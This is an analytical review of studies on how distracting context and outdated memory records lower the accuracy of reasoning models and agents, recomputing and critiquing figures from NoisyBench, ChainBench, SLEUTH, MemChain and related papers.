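The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The model that dropped by 80.6% was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1. The abstract of the conference version still gives the 80% figure.

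The size of this drop depends on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the 11 scores:

$$H = \frac{11}{\sum_{i=1}^{11} 1/x_i}$$

A score close to zero has a large reciprocal, which can dominate the sum used to calculate the harmonic mean. With hard distractors, the 8B model's TauBench Retail score fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. That dataset then contributed 72% of the sum, and the harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3. The ordinary average fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

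| Model | Ordinary average, no distractors | Ordinary average, hard distractors | Drop in ordinary average | Reported drop in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36% | 40.5% |
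| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% | 80.6% |

The scores in TauBench are also unusually strict, because a task counts as solved only if the model succeeds in all $k$ attempts. If $k$ is 4 and all tasks are equally hard, a score of 10.2% corresponds to a success rate of 57% per attempt, and a score of 0.8% still corresponds to a success rate of 30%.

The other datasets count a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is right. Where the original benchmark had no such rule, $k$ is usually 8. A model that is right in one attempt out of eight then scores the same as one that is right every time, so distractors could make a model much less reliable from run to run without lowering its score.

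Even with ordinary averages, hard distractors lowered every model's score by at least a fifth. The main results cover only one amount of each type of noise, so they show how large the loss is but not whether it happens gradually or suddenly as noise increases.

When Lee and colleagues mixed three types of distractors while keeping the total length constant, the mixture did more harm than any one type alone. They also compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors hurt larger models less. The biggest improvement was between 4 and 8 billion parameters, while the models with 14 and 32 billion performed almost the same.

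### Longer reasoning alongside lower accuracy

For four of the datasets, Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs (correlation -0.115), so distractor length alone probably does not explain the longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that models do more checking when a distractor looks relevant.

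However, the groups combine random documents, random chats and hard distractors. The most similar group probably contains mostly hard distractors, which differ from random text in ways other than similarity. A confusing distractor could also cause both longer reasoning and more errors, even if the extra reasoning did no harm. In that case, shortening the reasoning would not reduce the errors.

To control for differences in question difficulty, the researchers generated five answers per question, ranked them by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on MuSiQue and TauBench Retail. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks.

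This is stronger evidence, but length could still be a symptom of whatever causes the errors. Suppose a model usually reads the June note first and answers in 300 tokens. When it starts with the March note instead, it finds a contradiction and writes 2,000 tokens trying to resolve it. Its long answers will be wrong more often, but stopping it after 300 tokens would only make it give the March reading sooner.

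The researchers also measured uncertainty as they increased the number of hard distractors from zero to ten. For each token of the output, they calculated the entropy of the ten most likely candidates,

$$H_t = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. With natural logarithms, a model that is 99% sure of one of two candidates has an entropy of about 0.06, and one that is split 60 to 40 has an entropy of about 0.67. The average rose steadily with the number of distractors on all four datasets, without a sudden jump.

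The uncertainty score for each answer came from its ten highest values, and longer texts tend to have higher extremes. If the score includes the reasoning, greater length could explain part of the rise. The test also doesn't give accuracy for each number of distractors, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell as steadily as uncertainty rose.

### Experiments that set the length directly

Gema and colleagues asked the models for a specified amount of reasoning. Each question began with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ended by asking how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2. Between these two parts, the researchers inserted one to five distractors, either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code. There were 2,500 questions for each kind of distractor.

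For Claude and the open models, they set a maximum number of reasoning tokens and added instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In a second series of tests, they let the models decide how long to reason and ranked five answers per question by length. Lee and colleagues later adopted this second method.

| Model | Distractors | Reasoning length set by the researchers | Length chosen by the model |
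|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Probabilities | Fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Claude Opus 4 | Python code | Fell from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| o3 | Probabilities | Stable | Slight fall |
| o3 | Python code | Rose | Rose with one distractor, no clear trend with more |
| DeepSeek R1 | Probabilities | No comparable fall | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
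| DeepSeek R1 | Python code | No significant change | Stable |

Claude Opus 4's results are the best evidence that longer reasoning itself can cause errors. They also fit the simple calculation, since a model that starts near 100% has almost nothing to gain from further steps. DeepSeek R1's results show why it matters whether the length was set or only observed. Its longest answers to the probability questions were 40 points less accurate than its shortest, but asking it for more reasoning did not produce that decline. Much of the difference may therefore have come from attempts that were already going wrong.

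The experiment only partly controlled reasoning length, because the models did not follow the requested budgets exactly. A word such as "ultrathink" may also cue a model to treat the question as difficult, however long its reasoning is. On the probability questions, o3 wrote less than the other two models, which may partly explain its stability.

In their reasoning texts, models often focused on the distractors first, then considered the simple, correct answer, and finally returned to the distractors. In these cases, a user who read the whole text could have found the right answer in it.

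Lee and colleagues used the same kind of question to compare Qwen3-4B's attention in right and wrong answers. The model attended much more to the distractors when it answered wrongly. This fits the idea that distractors cause errors by drawing attention, though a model might also attend to them more because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Longer reasoning is not always harmful when the context contains distractors. Gema and colleagues did not find that it hurt accuracy on GSM-IC, a set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant details. In one of their own tests, adding distractors improved accuracy. The questions in that test imitated famous paradoxes. One mentioned a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often tried to solve the paradox instead. With more distractors, they recognised the paradox less often, and o3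 in particular gave the simple answer more often.

On logic puzzles, a larger reasoning budget raised o3's accuracy only at the 8-by-8 size, the one size without distracting clues. Changes on the smaller puzzles were within the margin of error. This pattern fits the view that reasoning helps more when the input is clean. But the 8-by-8 puzzles were also the largest and needed the most reasoning steps, which could also explain the gain.

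In another test, Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from details of their lives. Without reasoning, its predictions depended mostly on study hours, the best predictor. With more reasoning, they depended more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades poorly, and its errors grew. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely fixed this. When such examples are available, they may therefore reduce the influence of plausible but irrelevant details on long reasoning.

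### Agents that search and calculate

An agent can carry a mistake further than a chain of thought can, because it also decides what to look up next. If the clinic's assistant takes 141/88 as the current reading and searches for that number, the search will return more passages about March, which will increase the interference load for the next step.

Lee and colleagues gave tools, including a retriever and a calculator, to three open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. These agents did better than the same models without tools when the input was clean, but worse in all three noisy conditions. The researchers suggest that the agents trusted tool results too much, reused guesses influenced by distractors and searched again with a contaminated context.

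These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. Turning off repeated searches, for example, would show how much of the damage they cause. A loop in which each bad search makes the next one worse could also produce sudden failure in single runs, but the published chart can't show this because it gives only averages at one noise level. It also doesn't show whether larger models have the same problem.

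### Failing to find the right idea and failing to ignore the wrong one

A wrong answer from a noisy context has several possible causes. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, separated them with research questions that doctoral students wrote from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Each question came with a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average, and a list of the concepts needed to answer it. The 14 models received one of four inputs:

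- the question alone
- the question and the needed concepts
- the question and the documents that contain these concepts
- the question, those documents and distractors on related topics

In a clinic, the question might be whether to change a patient's dose. The concept would be the dosing rule, the relevant document would be the protocol that contains it, and the distractors would be protocols for similar drugs. If the model applies the rule correctly when given the rule alone but fails when given the protocol, it has trouble extracting the rule. If it fails only when the other protocols are included, it has trouble ignoring them.

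The total loss is therefore the sum of two differences. On average, models scored 75.4% with the concepts, 62.9% with the relevant documents and 51.2% with distractors added:

$$\underbrace{75.4 - 51.2}_{24.2} = \underbrace{(75.4 - 62.9)}_{\text{extraction: } 12.5} + \underbrace{(62.9 - 51.2)}_{\text{noise: } 11.7}$$

| Model | Question alone | Concepts | Relevant documents | With distractors | Lost in extraction | Lost to noise |
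|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 13.5 | -1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 9.5 | 19.3 |

Distractors barely hurt GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so noise does not always cause large losses in reasoning models. Both still lost more than 12 points in extraction. A filter that removed every distractor would help Qwen3-Max a lot but these two very little. Models from later in 2026 have also done well on some tasks with competing material, such as the *VELD-QA* questions with every gold page in the context. However, the experiments that set reasoning length directly all used models from 2025 or earlier.

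Twelve of the 14 models scored lower with the full set of documents than with no documents, though one dropped by only 0.3 points. Ying and colleagues explain this as a failure to switch between two ways of reasoning, in which a model abandons workable reasoning based on its parametric knowledge but does not build a new line of reasoning from the documents. For example, a nurse's assistant might know how to adjust a common drug, drop that approach when it receives four protocols, and then mix up their rules.

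The drop in accuracy fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. A direct test would count the questions that a model solved without documents but failed with them, and check whether its reasoning had abandoned the earlier approach. The published error counts have no category for this. Flawed reasoning was common in every condition except the one with concepts. Among 50 wrong answers per model, a grading model found reasoning errors in an average of 40 with the full set, 37 with relevant documents only and 39 with the question alone.

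The same analysis measured the share of needed concepts that appeared in the reasoning of five models. It was 28% whether the models received the question alone, relevant documents, or relevant documents with distractors added. When the models received the concepts directly, it was 69%. Distractors therefore did not reduce the average number of needed concepts in the reasoning, but they may have disrupted how the models used those concepts.

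Accuracy also fell as the number of distractor documents increased. Ying and colleagues describe the decline as gradual but not linear. They compared different questions that happened to have different numbers of distractors, so the questions with more distractors may also have been harder in other ways. Adding distractors one at a time to the same question would give a more reliable curve.

Two features of the benchmark weaken the comparison with the question alone. Its creators kept a question only if a test model failed it three times without help, yet the 14 models answered 55.9% of these questions correctly without documents. Either the screening failed to remove some easy questions or the automatic grading was too generous. The researchers also cut long texts to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. If they applied this limit to all documents together, adding distractors could have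 pushed out some of the evidence, and the resulting errors would be attributed to noise.

### Rewarding a model for citing the evidence

Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change how a model reasons. The model made three attempts at each question, and training made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. They compared a reward for correct answers alone with one that also rewarded citing helpful material. To earn the citation reward, the model had to copy or paraphrase this material in a marked part of its reasoning, and a second model checked that part against a reference text.

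Suppose the clinic's assistant makes three attempts. The first cites the June note and answers 128/82, the second gives the same answer without citing the note, and the third cites the March note and answers 141/88. A reward for correct answers gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, so it encourages the first two attempts equally. If the citation reward adds a point for citing the June note, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and only the first attempt is above average.

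The table gives the harmonic means, with one correction.

| Model | Distractors | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Reward for correct answers and citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random documents | 35.7 | 38.1 | 44.6 (printed as 55.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | Random chats | 34.8 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random documents | 11.6 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
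| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random chats | 23.0 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random documents | 45.5 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Random chats | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | Hard | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The 11 scores behind the printed 55.5 have a harmonic mean of about 44.6, so the improvement over the untrained model is 25%, not the reported 55%. Most of the citation reward's advantage over the simpler reward in this row comes from BBEH-Mini, where the score rose from 15.9% to 33.4%. Without that dataset, the advantage is about 2 points.

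In the other rows, the citation reward adds between 0.2 and 4.9 points to the simpler reward's scores. The largest reported gain over an untrained model is 306%, for the 8B model with hard distractors. This figure is again so high in large part because it uses the harmonic mean. The ordinary average rose 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. Most of that increase came from the reward for correct answers, which alone raised the average to 39.7.

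The results on question answering are less consistent. With hard distractors and a reward that included citations, the 8B model scored 2 to 4 points lower on all three question-answering datasets, while Qwen3-30B scored about 2 points higher. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

The reward seems to change how models reason. The share of chains of thought that followed a distractor fell during training, and the trained models also did better without distractors. The citation reward is also attractive for a clinic because it pushes the model towards the patient's file, whereas Amiraz and colleagues' training mostly pushed models towards parametric knowledge.

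Other remedies worked less well in Lee and colleagues' tests. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lowered the average score in eight of nine cases. A prompt designed for searching long contexts had little effect on the Qwen models, and it lowered the 8B model's average score by 27% when the noise was random chats. Three methods that automatically rewrite the prompt or collect useful notes also helped little, partly because the models doing the rewriting were exposed to the same noise.

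*GSM-Noise* (2026) reports better results for simpler methods. It has the model clean up the input before reasoning. Prompting alone improved performance by 2–12%, supervised fine-tuning by 4–13% and reinforcement learning by 3–25%. The two studies used different tasks and taught different skills, so they do not directly contradict each other. Removing an irrelevant detail from a short problem is also easier than finding the relevant part of a text with more than 12,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues cut off their fine-tuning examples at 8,192 tokens and limited reinforcement learning prompts to 4,096, so their models faced much longer distractors in testing than in training.

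## Tests of agents that combine reasoning with a memory store

An agent with a memory store can reuse its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again, but those conclusions can go out of date. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two small models and found that reasoning afresh before each action prevented far more errors than keeping the old reasoning did. Structured notes and reminders have also improved agents' results, although some of the gains have little to do with interference. None of the main experiments in these studies raises the number of conflicting memories step by step, so they show more about whether a memory store helps than about how it fails.

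### How an outdated record reaches the answer

The clinic's assistant uses its memory store in four steps:

1. Writing: after the March visit, it stores "current blood pressure 141/88".
2. Retrieving: in July, it searches the store for records that match the nurse's question.
3. Selecting: it decides which of these records the model will see, and in what form.
4. Reasoning: the model works out an answer and may write its conclusion back to the store.

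Interference can enter at every step. The March record becomes false in June and stays in the store unless the assistant replaces it. It may match the question better than a June record that says "128/82 at follow-up", because it contains the word "current". A summary of both records may drop the dates. If the model adopts the March value and stores its conclusion, two records then support the wrong answer. A similar loop may explain why the tool-using agents in NoisyBench did worse than models without tools when the input was noisy.

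The design of the store affects whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly. If the store keeps every reading and the search returns three at random, the current reading always reaches the model while there are at most three readings, but only half the time with six and a quarter with twelve. A store that overwrites the old reading has no such threshold. If it misses 5% of updates, 5% of its values are outdated, whether the reading has changed twice or 200 times.

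### Reasoning again or keeping the old reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi gave their agents a small file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. An agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switched a random file from locked to unlocked or the reverse. The job reported which file had changed but not its new state, which the agent could work out from the file's earlier state.

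All commands and announcements stayed in the prompt. The researchers varied whether the agent reasoned before each command and how much of its earlier writing they kept. They measured the violation rate, the share of attempted moves and deletions that involved a locked file. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The 8-turn values for the reasoning agents were calculated from the published range and differences.

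| Reasoning before each command | Earlier writing kept | 8 turns, 3 lock changes | 16 turns, 7 lock changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 1.7% |

In the short episodes, reasoning prevented most violations even when the researchers deleted it before the next turn. Keeping the reasoning lowered the violation rate by only another 0.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The second model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a violation rate of 15.2% without reasoning and between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

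Keeping the reasoning helped more in the long episodes, where it lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. These two episode lengths are the closest the agent studies come to a graded interference load. However, the long episodes had more turns as well as more lock changes, and two lengths are too few to show whether the rate changes gradually or suddenly.

Stored reasoning also helped agents that did not reason before acting. Such agents write no reasoning to store, so Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decision points per model from episodes in which the agent had reasoned, and had the model give its next command directly. Qwen3-8B broke the rule 5.25 times per 100 decisions when the prompt included only the earlier commands, and 1.25 times when it also included the earlier reasoning and replies. When the model reasoned afresh without the earlier reasoning and replies, it broke the rule 0.5 times per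 100 decisions. The corresponding rates for Qwen3.5-9B were 9.75, 1.25 and 1.0.

By this measure, stored reasoning helped nearly as much as fresh reasoning. But some of the improvement came from the agent moving fewer files, which gave it fewer chances to break the rule but left the job unfinished. With the stored reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files when it acted directly, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh.

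Most of the violations without reasoning occurred even though the model had the right information. In 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations involving log files, the model moved a file whose value was last stated as "locked" and had not changed since.

In a further test, the researchers placed an accurate table of every file's state directly before the command. Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it wrote its own reasoning. It also attempted more than twice as many moves with the table, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32. Reasoning seems to have helped largely by connecting a file's state to the rule about locked files. The large difference in the main results therefore overstates how much reasoning protects against interference.

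### When a stored note goes out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested outdated notes more directly. They selected 75 cases per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file's lock had changed, which made moving the file a violation.

Without reasoning or notes, Qwen3-8B wrongly moved the newly locked file in 10 of the 75 cases. With its earlier, now outdated notes in the prompt, it did so in 31. Adding fresh reasoning to the notes reduced the errors to 21, still more than without either, even though the locking of the file was the most recent event in the prompt.

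In all 21 remaining errors, the lock on the same file had also changed earlier in the episode. The researchers suspected that the model confused the announcements, so they labelled each one with its position, such as "Event after command 4". The labels did not state whether a file was locked. In a rerun, they reduced the errors from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned, but had no clear effect when it didn't. A clinic could similarly date every record, though this experiment suggests that the model also has to reason about the dates.

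Notes were useful while they remained true. When a note correctly recorded that a file was locked, keeping the note cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 19 to 3. The same note can mislead the agent on the next turn if it is no longer true.

Fresh reasoning can also mislead the model. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after its own reasoning. When given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though the history in the prompt still showed that the file was locked.

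### Storing methods instead of facts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a memory store from solved problems. Its records describe such things as the type of problem, the important constraints and the solution steps. These methods don't go out of date the way a blood-pressure reading does. The system retrieves similar records for each new problem so that the model can write less reasoning of its own.

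The researchers used a prompt called Chain of Draft to shorten the reasoning. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and the average number of tokens it generated.

| Question set | Full reasoning | Shortened | Shortened, with memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.4% (299 tokens) | 67.9% (51) | 89.3% (187) |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 72.8% (569) | 43.0% (100) | 71.0% (460) |
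| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 60.8% (321) | 41.0% (46) | 70.5% (143) |
| MMLU-Sci (science) | 62.1% (453) | 60.4% (48) | 67.0% (277) |

With memories, the model recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on both mathematics sets, but its reasoning also became longer again. On MATH, it wrote 460 tokens with memories, about 81% of the length of its full reasoning. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the stored methods from the effect of writing more. The evidence is stronger for BBH, where the model beat its full-reasoning score with less than half the tokens.

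The researchers attribute the gains to relevant memories rather than to a longer context, but their comparison of search methods only partly supports this. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy was 43.0% without memories, 50.2% with randomly chosen ones and 56.2% with the best search method. Random memories produced more than half of the gain, perhaps because any worked solution leads the model to write out its steps.

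The memories helped most when the reasoning was shortest. In a test with TokenSkip, which leaves out less important tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.1% on GSM8K at a compression ratio of 0.4 and 52.6% at the more severe ratio of 0.1. Memories raised these scores by 8.8 and 17.5 points, respectively. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from shortening a "collapse", but the scores at these two ratios don't show a sudden drop.

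Accuracy also depended on the form and number of the memories retrieved. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, a summary of a solved problem raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 55.0% to 61.7%, while the complete reasoning for a solved problem lowered it to 43.3%. Retrieving 20 memories instead of a smaller number lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy. Even correct records can therefore lower accuracy. Most of the records came from checked solutions, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of noisier memories to future work.

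### Keeping confirmed facts apart from guesses

An agent that searches for information also has to remember what it has already found. Liu (2026), in *Track, Rank, Crack*, developed a format for this called SLEUTH. After every search, the agent writes out three lists:

- confirmed facts, each with its source
- possible answers, ranked by the evidence for them
- open questions, the most important of which determines the next search

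Liu tested SLEUTH with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions that require combining two to four facts. The agent had 20 turns, and each search returned three paragraphs. The comparison agent, ReAct, also alternates between reasoning and searching but keeps no separate notes. On the four-fact questions, SLEUTH raised accuracy from 42.0% to 53.1%. An unstructured notepad did not help (41.7%), but the list of confirmed facts alone raised accuracy to 49.9%.

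This suggests that structure preserves useful content, but SLEUTH was also instructed to copy the wording of its sources, and the benchmark marks an answer wrong if it contains extra words. On the two-fact questions, 5.2 points of SLEUTH's 11.9-point advantage came from making fewer of these errors. On the four-fact questions, both agents made them equally often, so they don't explain SLEUTH's advantage there.

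SLEUTH also required the agent to commit to an answer at turn 14 if it had confirmed at least two facts. Without this rule, the agent often kept checking until it ran out of turns. In 92% of these unfinished attempts, the agent had the right answer somewhere in its history but never gave it to the user. The table breaks down the outcomes on the four-fact questions. Its last column, calculated from the other two, includes some correct answers with extra words.

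| Agent | Correct | Ran out of turns | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.0% | 17.8% | 40.2% |
| SLEUTH without the commitment rule | 49.1% | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| SLEUTH with the commitment rule | 53.1% | 11.1% | 35.8% |

The commitment rule turned 13.6 points of unfinished attempts into 4.0 points of correct answers and 9.6 points of wrong ones. This raised accuracy but might not be an improvement in the clinic, because most of the visible failures became silent ones.

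The gain of up to 19 points comes from a second model, GLM-5. With the same prompt as Sonnet, GLM-5 followed the format on only about 15% of turns and answered 29.9% of the four-fact questions correctly. After Liu adapted the prompt and added a program that rejected any response without the three lists, GLM-5 followed the format on about 99% of turns and its accuracy rose to 48.9%.

However, GLM-5 scored 37.8% as an ordinary ReAct agent, so about 8 of the 19 points made up for the loss caused by a format that the model mostly didn't follow. The advantage over ReAct was 11 points. Liu changed the prompt and added the check at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

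Liu also varied the number of paragraphs that each search returned.

| Paragraphs per search | SLEUTH | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ("sparse") | 46.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 | 53.1% | 42.0% |
| 5 ("noisy") | 53.6% | 42.7% |

SLEUTH stayed 10 to 11 points ahead of the other agent throughout. But the "noisy" setting did not lower either agent's accuracy, so the extra paragraphs caused no measurable interference. The table shows that structure helps when retrieval is sparse, but the experiment did not test resistance to misleading documents.

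One rule in SLEUTH could make outdated facts more harmful. The agent never removes a confirmed fact during a task. If $F_t$ is the set of confirmed facts after turn $t$, then

$$F_{t-1} \subseteq F_t.$$

This keeps the agent from losing early discoveries. In the clinic, though, 141/88 would stay on the list of confirmed facts even after the agent found the June reading. Liu acknowledges that the rule can entrench early mistakes and that the benchmarks contain no contradictory or time-sensitive sources.

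### Filtering records before the model sees them

A separate component can sort out the records before the answering model receives them. Ma, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MemChain*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to do this. It receives the question and up to 24 retrieved records, then works in four stages:

1. It plans what evidence the question needs, including whether it concerns the present or the past.
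2. It arranges the relevant records in order and notes how they relate, for example that one updates another.
3. It keeps, drops, merges or shortens records, or adds a conclusion such as a duration.
4. It passes a short list of evidence to the answering model, with every item tied to a retrieved record.

For the clinic's question, the final list might contain only "128/82, measured in June, replaces 141/88".

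On LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations, GPT-4.1 mini answered 69.8% correctly with MemChain. The best competing system, SimpleMem, reached 63.7%. MemChain passed an average of 143 tokens of evidence to the answering model, compared with 3,491 for SimpleMem.

Accuracy depended on both structure and training. It fell to 63.6% without the plan and to 55.8% without the record of how the evidence fits together. An untrained model given only instructions for the format reached 49.4%, well below SimpleMem. As with GLM-5 and SLEUTH, a demanding format did harm when the model couldn't use it properly.

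The evidence on outdated information is more limited. LongMemEval-S, a second benchmark, includes questions about facts that change during a conversation. GPT-4.1 mini answered 41.0% of these correctly with the full conversation in its context, 69.2% with the memory system Mem0 and 75.6% with MemChain. The stronger GPT-4.1 scored 61.5%, 75.6% and 78.2%. Both models did better when given selected information, although the stronger one also did better with the full conversation.

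These comparisons don't isolate the effect of filtering, because Ma and colleagues' main results don't include a test where the answering model receives the same retrieved records unfiltered. Filtering can also remove information the model needs. On questions about a user's preferences, GPT-4.1 mini scored 60.0% with the full conversation and 46.7% with MemChain.

### Selective reminders and the whole memory

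Agents sometimes ignore information that is still in their context. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an airline agent that read in a customer's record that he was a regular member, but later gave him compensation because he claimed Gold status. They added a second agent that watches the first, keeps a memory store and decides before each step whether to send a reminder. In this case, the second agent told the first to rely on the verified record.

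The researchers tested variants of this system on 278 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the tasks and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 managed the memory. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What Sonnet received | Tasks solved out of 278 |
|---|---|
| No help | 153 |
| The whole memory at every step | 163 |
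| A reminder when Opus chose to send one | 170 |
| A reminder at every step | 171 |
| Reminders from Opus without a memory store | 169 |
| Records retrieved by Mem0 | 169 |

The agent solved seven more tasks with selective reminders than when it was shown its whole memory. This fits the idea that irrelevant records distract the agent, but it tried each task only once per variant, so a difference of seven could easily be chance. The count for the same selective setup also differed a little between this comparison and the study's main results, which list 172 solved tasks.

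Wu and colleagues prefer selective reminders because these scored highest when the three industries were weighted equally. But reminders at every step did just as well on the plain count, so the experiment provides little evidence that withholding reminders at some steps matters.

Opus also helped almost as much without a memory store. Much of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model checking the recent steps, which would help even if nothing had interfered with the agent's memory. The variant without a store was less consistent, though, solving the most telephone tasks but doing worse than unaided Sonnet on the airline tasks.

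A weak memory agent can reduce performance. When the researchers used an untrained Qwen3.5-27B as the memory agent, the average reward on a set of command-line tasks fell from 0.709 to 0.693. After they trained the model, the average reward rose to 0.734.

### Why ChainBench gives perfect and zero scores

The most extreme results come from simulated robots. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChainBench, a benchmark in which a robot first sees which of two drawers holds an object. Further episodes in the same scene then add other records to its memory. Finally, the robot must choose between the two closed drawers, and nothing it can see at that point reveals which one holds the object.

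With its full memory, the system chose correctly in all 202 of these chains of episodes. Without memory, it chose correctly in 53.0%, about the rate expected from guessing. When it worked from a stale record instead, it chose correctly in none of the 97 chains where a later record had changed the object's location.

The design produces much of this contrast. There are only two drawers, so an object that has moved from one must be in the other. A system that always names the old drawer must then be wrong, so the zero follows from how the researchers defined the condition.

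The perfect score is real, but the researchers had removed most sources of error. They curated the records and specified in advance which ones were the latest. They also used a fixed rule, not a language model, to extract the drawer from the retrieved record. In a separate check, a simple search for the most similar-looking record missed the relevant one in each of the 211 chains, so the result depends heavily on how the system retrieves records.

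ChainBench also shows how an average can hide complete failures. A baseline that remembered only the first location was right in 52.0% of the 202 chains, which looks like guessing. But 52.0% is 105 chains, exactly the number left after subtracting the 97 rewritten ones. The baseline therefore probably got every unchanged chain right and every changed chain wrong. If a share $r$ of the facts has changed, the accuracy of such a system is

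$$A(r) = 1 - r.$$

The system fails completely on every changed fact, but its average score falls in a straight line as more facts change, which looks like graceful degradation. A clinic could see the same steady decline if its assistant never updated the records.

Luo and colleagues also tested robot systems that store what they learn as numbers inside a neural network, using a task that requires remembering a colour. They replaced stored records in 388 pairs of trials and counted how often the outcome changed from success to failure or the reverse. Replacements with a different colour changed 14.2% of outcomes, but replacements with the same colour changed 13.1%. Even the smallest possible change to the stored numbers, together with the procedure for inserting it, changed 11.9%, while exact repeats of a trial changed none.

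A changed outcome is therefore weak evidence that a system used the fact in its memory. The robots in this test also did little better than guessing, so a small effect of the colour itself would be hard to detect. In another experiment, keeping records in a trained memory component lowered the success rate to 10.2%, from 18.4% when the memory was empty.

### Removing outdated values

SleepGate, the sleep-inspired remedy from *Learning to Forget*, changes the keys and values that a language model keeps for earlier tokens while it processes a text. It doesn't operate on a memory store of written records.

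The method marks an entry as outdated when a later entry seems to concern the same subject. From time to time, a small network gives each entry a retention score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The version used in the experiments then adds

$$b_i = \beta \log r_i$$

to the entry's attention score. Since softmax takes the exponential of each score, this multiplies the entry's weight before normalisation by $r_i^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 5$, an entry with a retention score of 0.01 keeps only one ten-billionth of its original weight. Another version merges or deletes entries.

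*Learning to Forget* reports 99.5% accuracy at an interference depth of 5 and 97.0% at a depth of 10, where a greater depth means more outdated values. Five other methods, including leaving all entries unchanged, stayed below 18% at all seven depths tested. However, the model had only 793,000 parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of the small models in most other tests. Qwen2.5-7B could recall the latest of 32 values almost perfectly in a similar task without such help. The other methods may therefore have done poorly because the tiny model had not learned the task, in addition to any effect of interference.

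SleepGate loses the older values, as does the simulated task boundary in Wang and Sun's tests. A written memory store can avoid this loss by keeping the old record and marking it as replaced, as long as the agent checks the mark.

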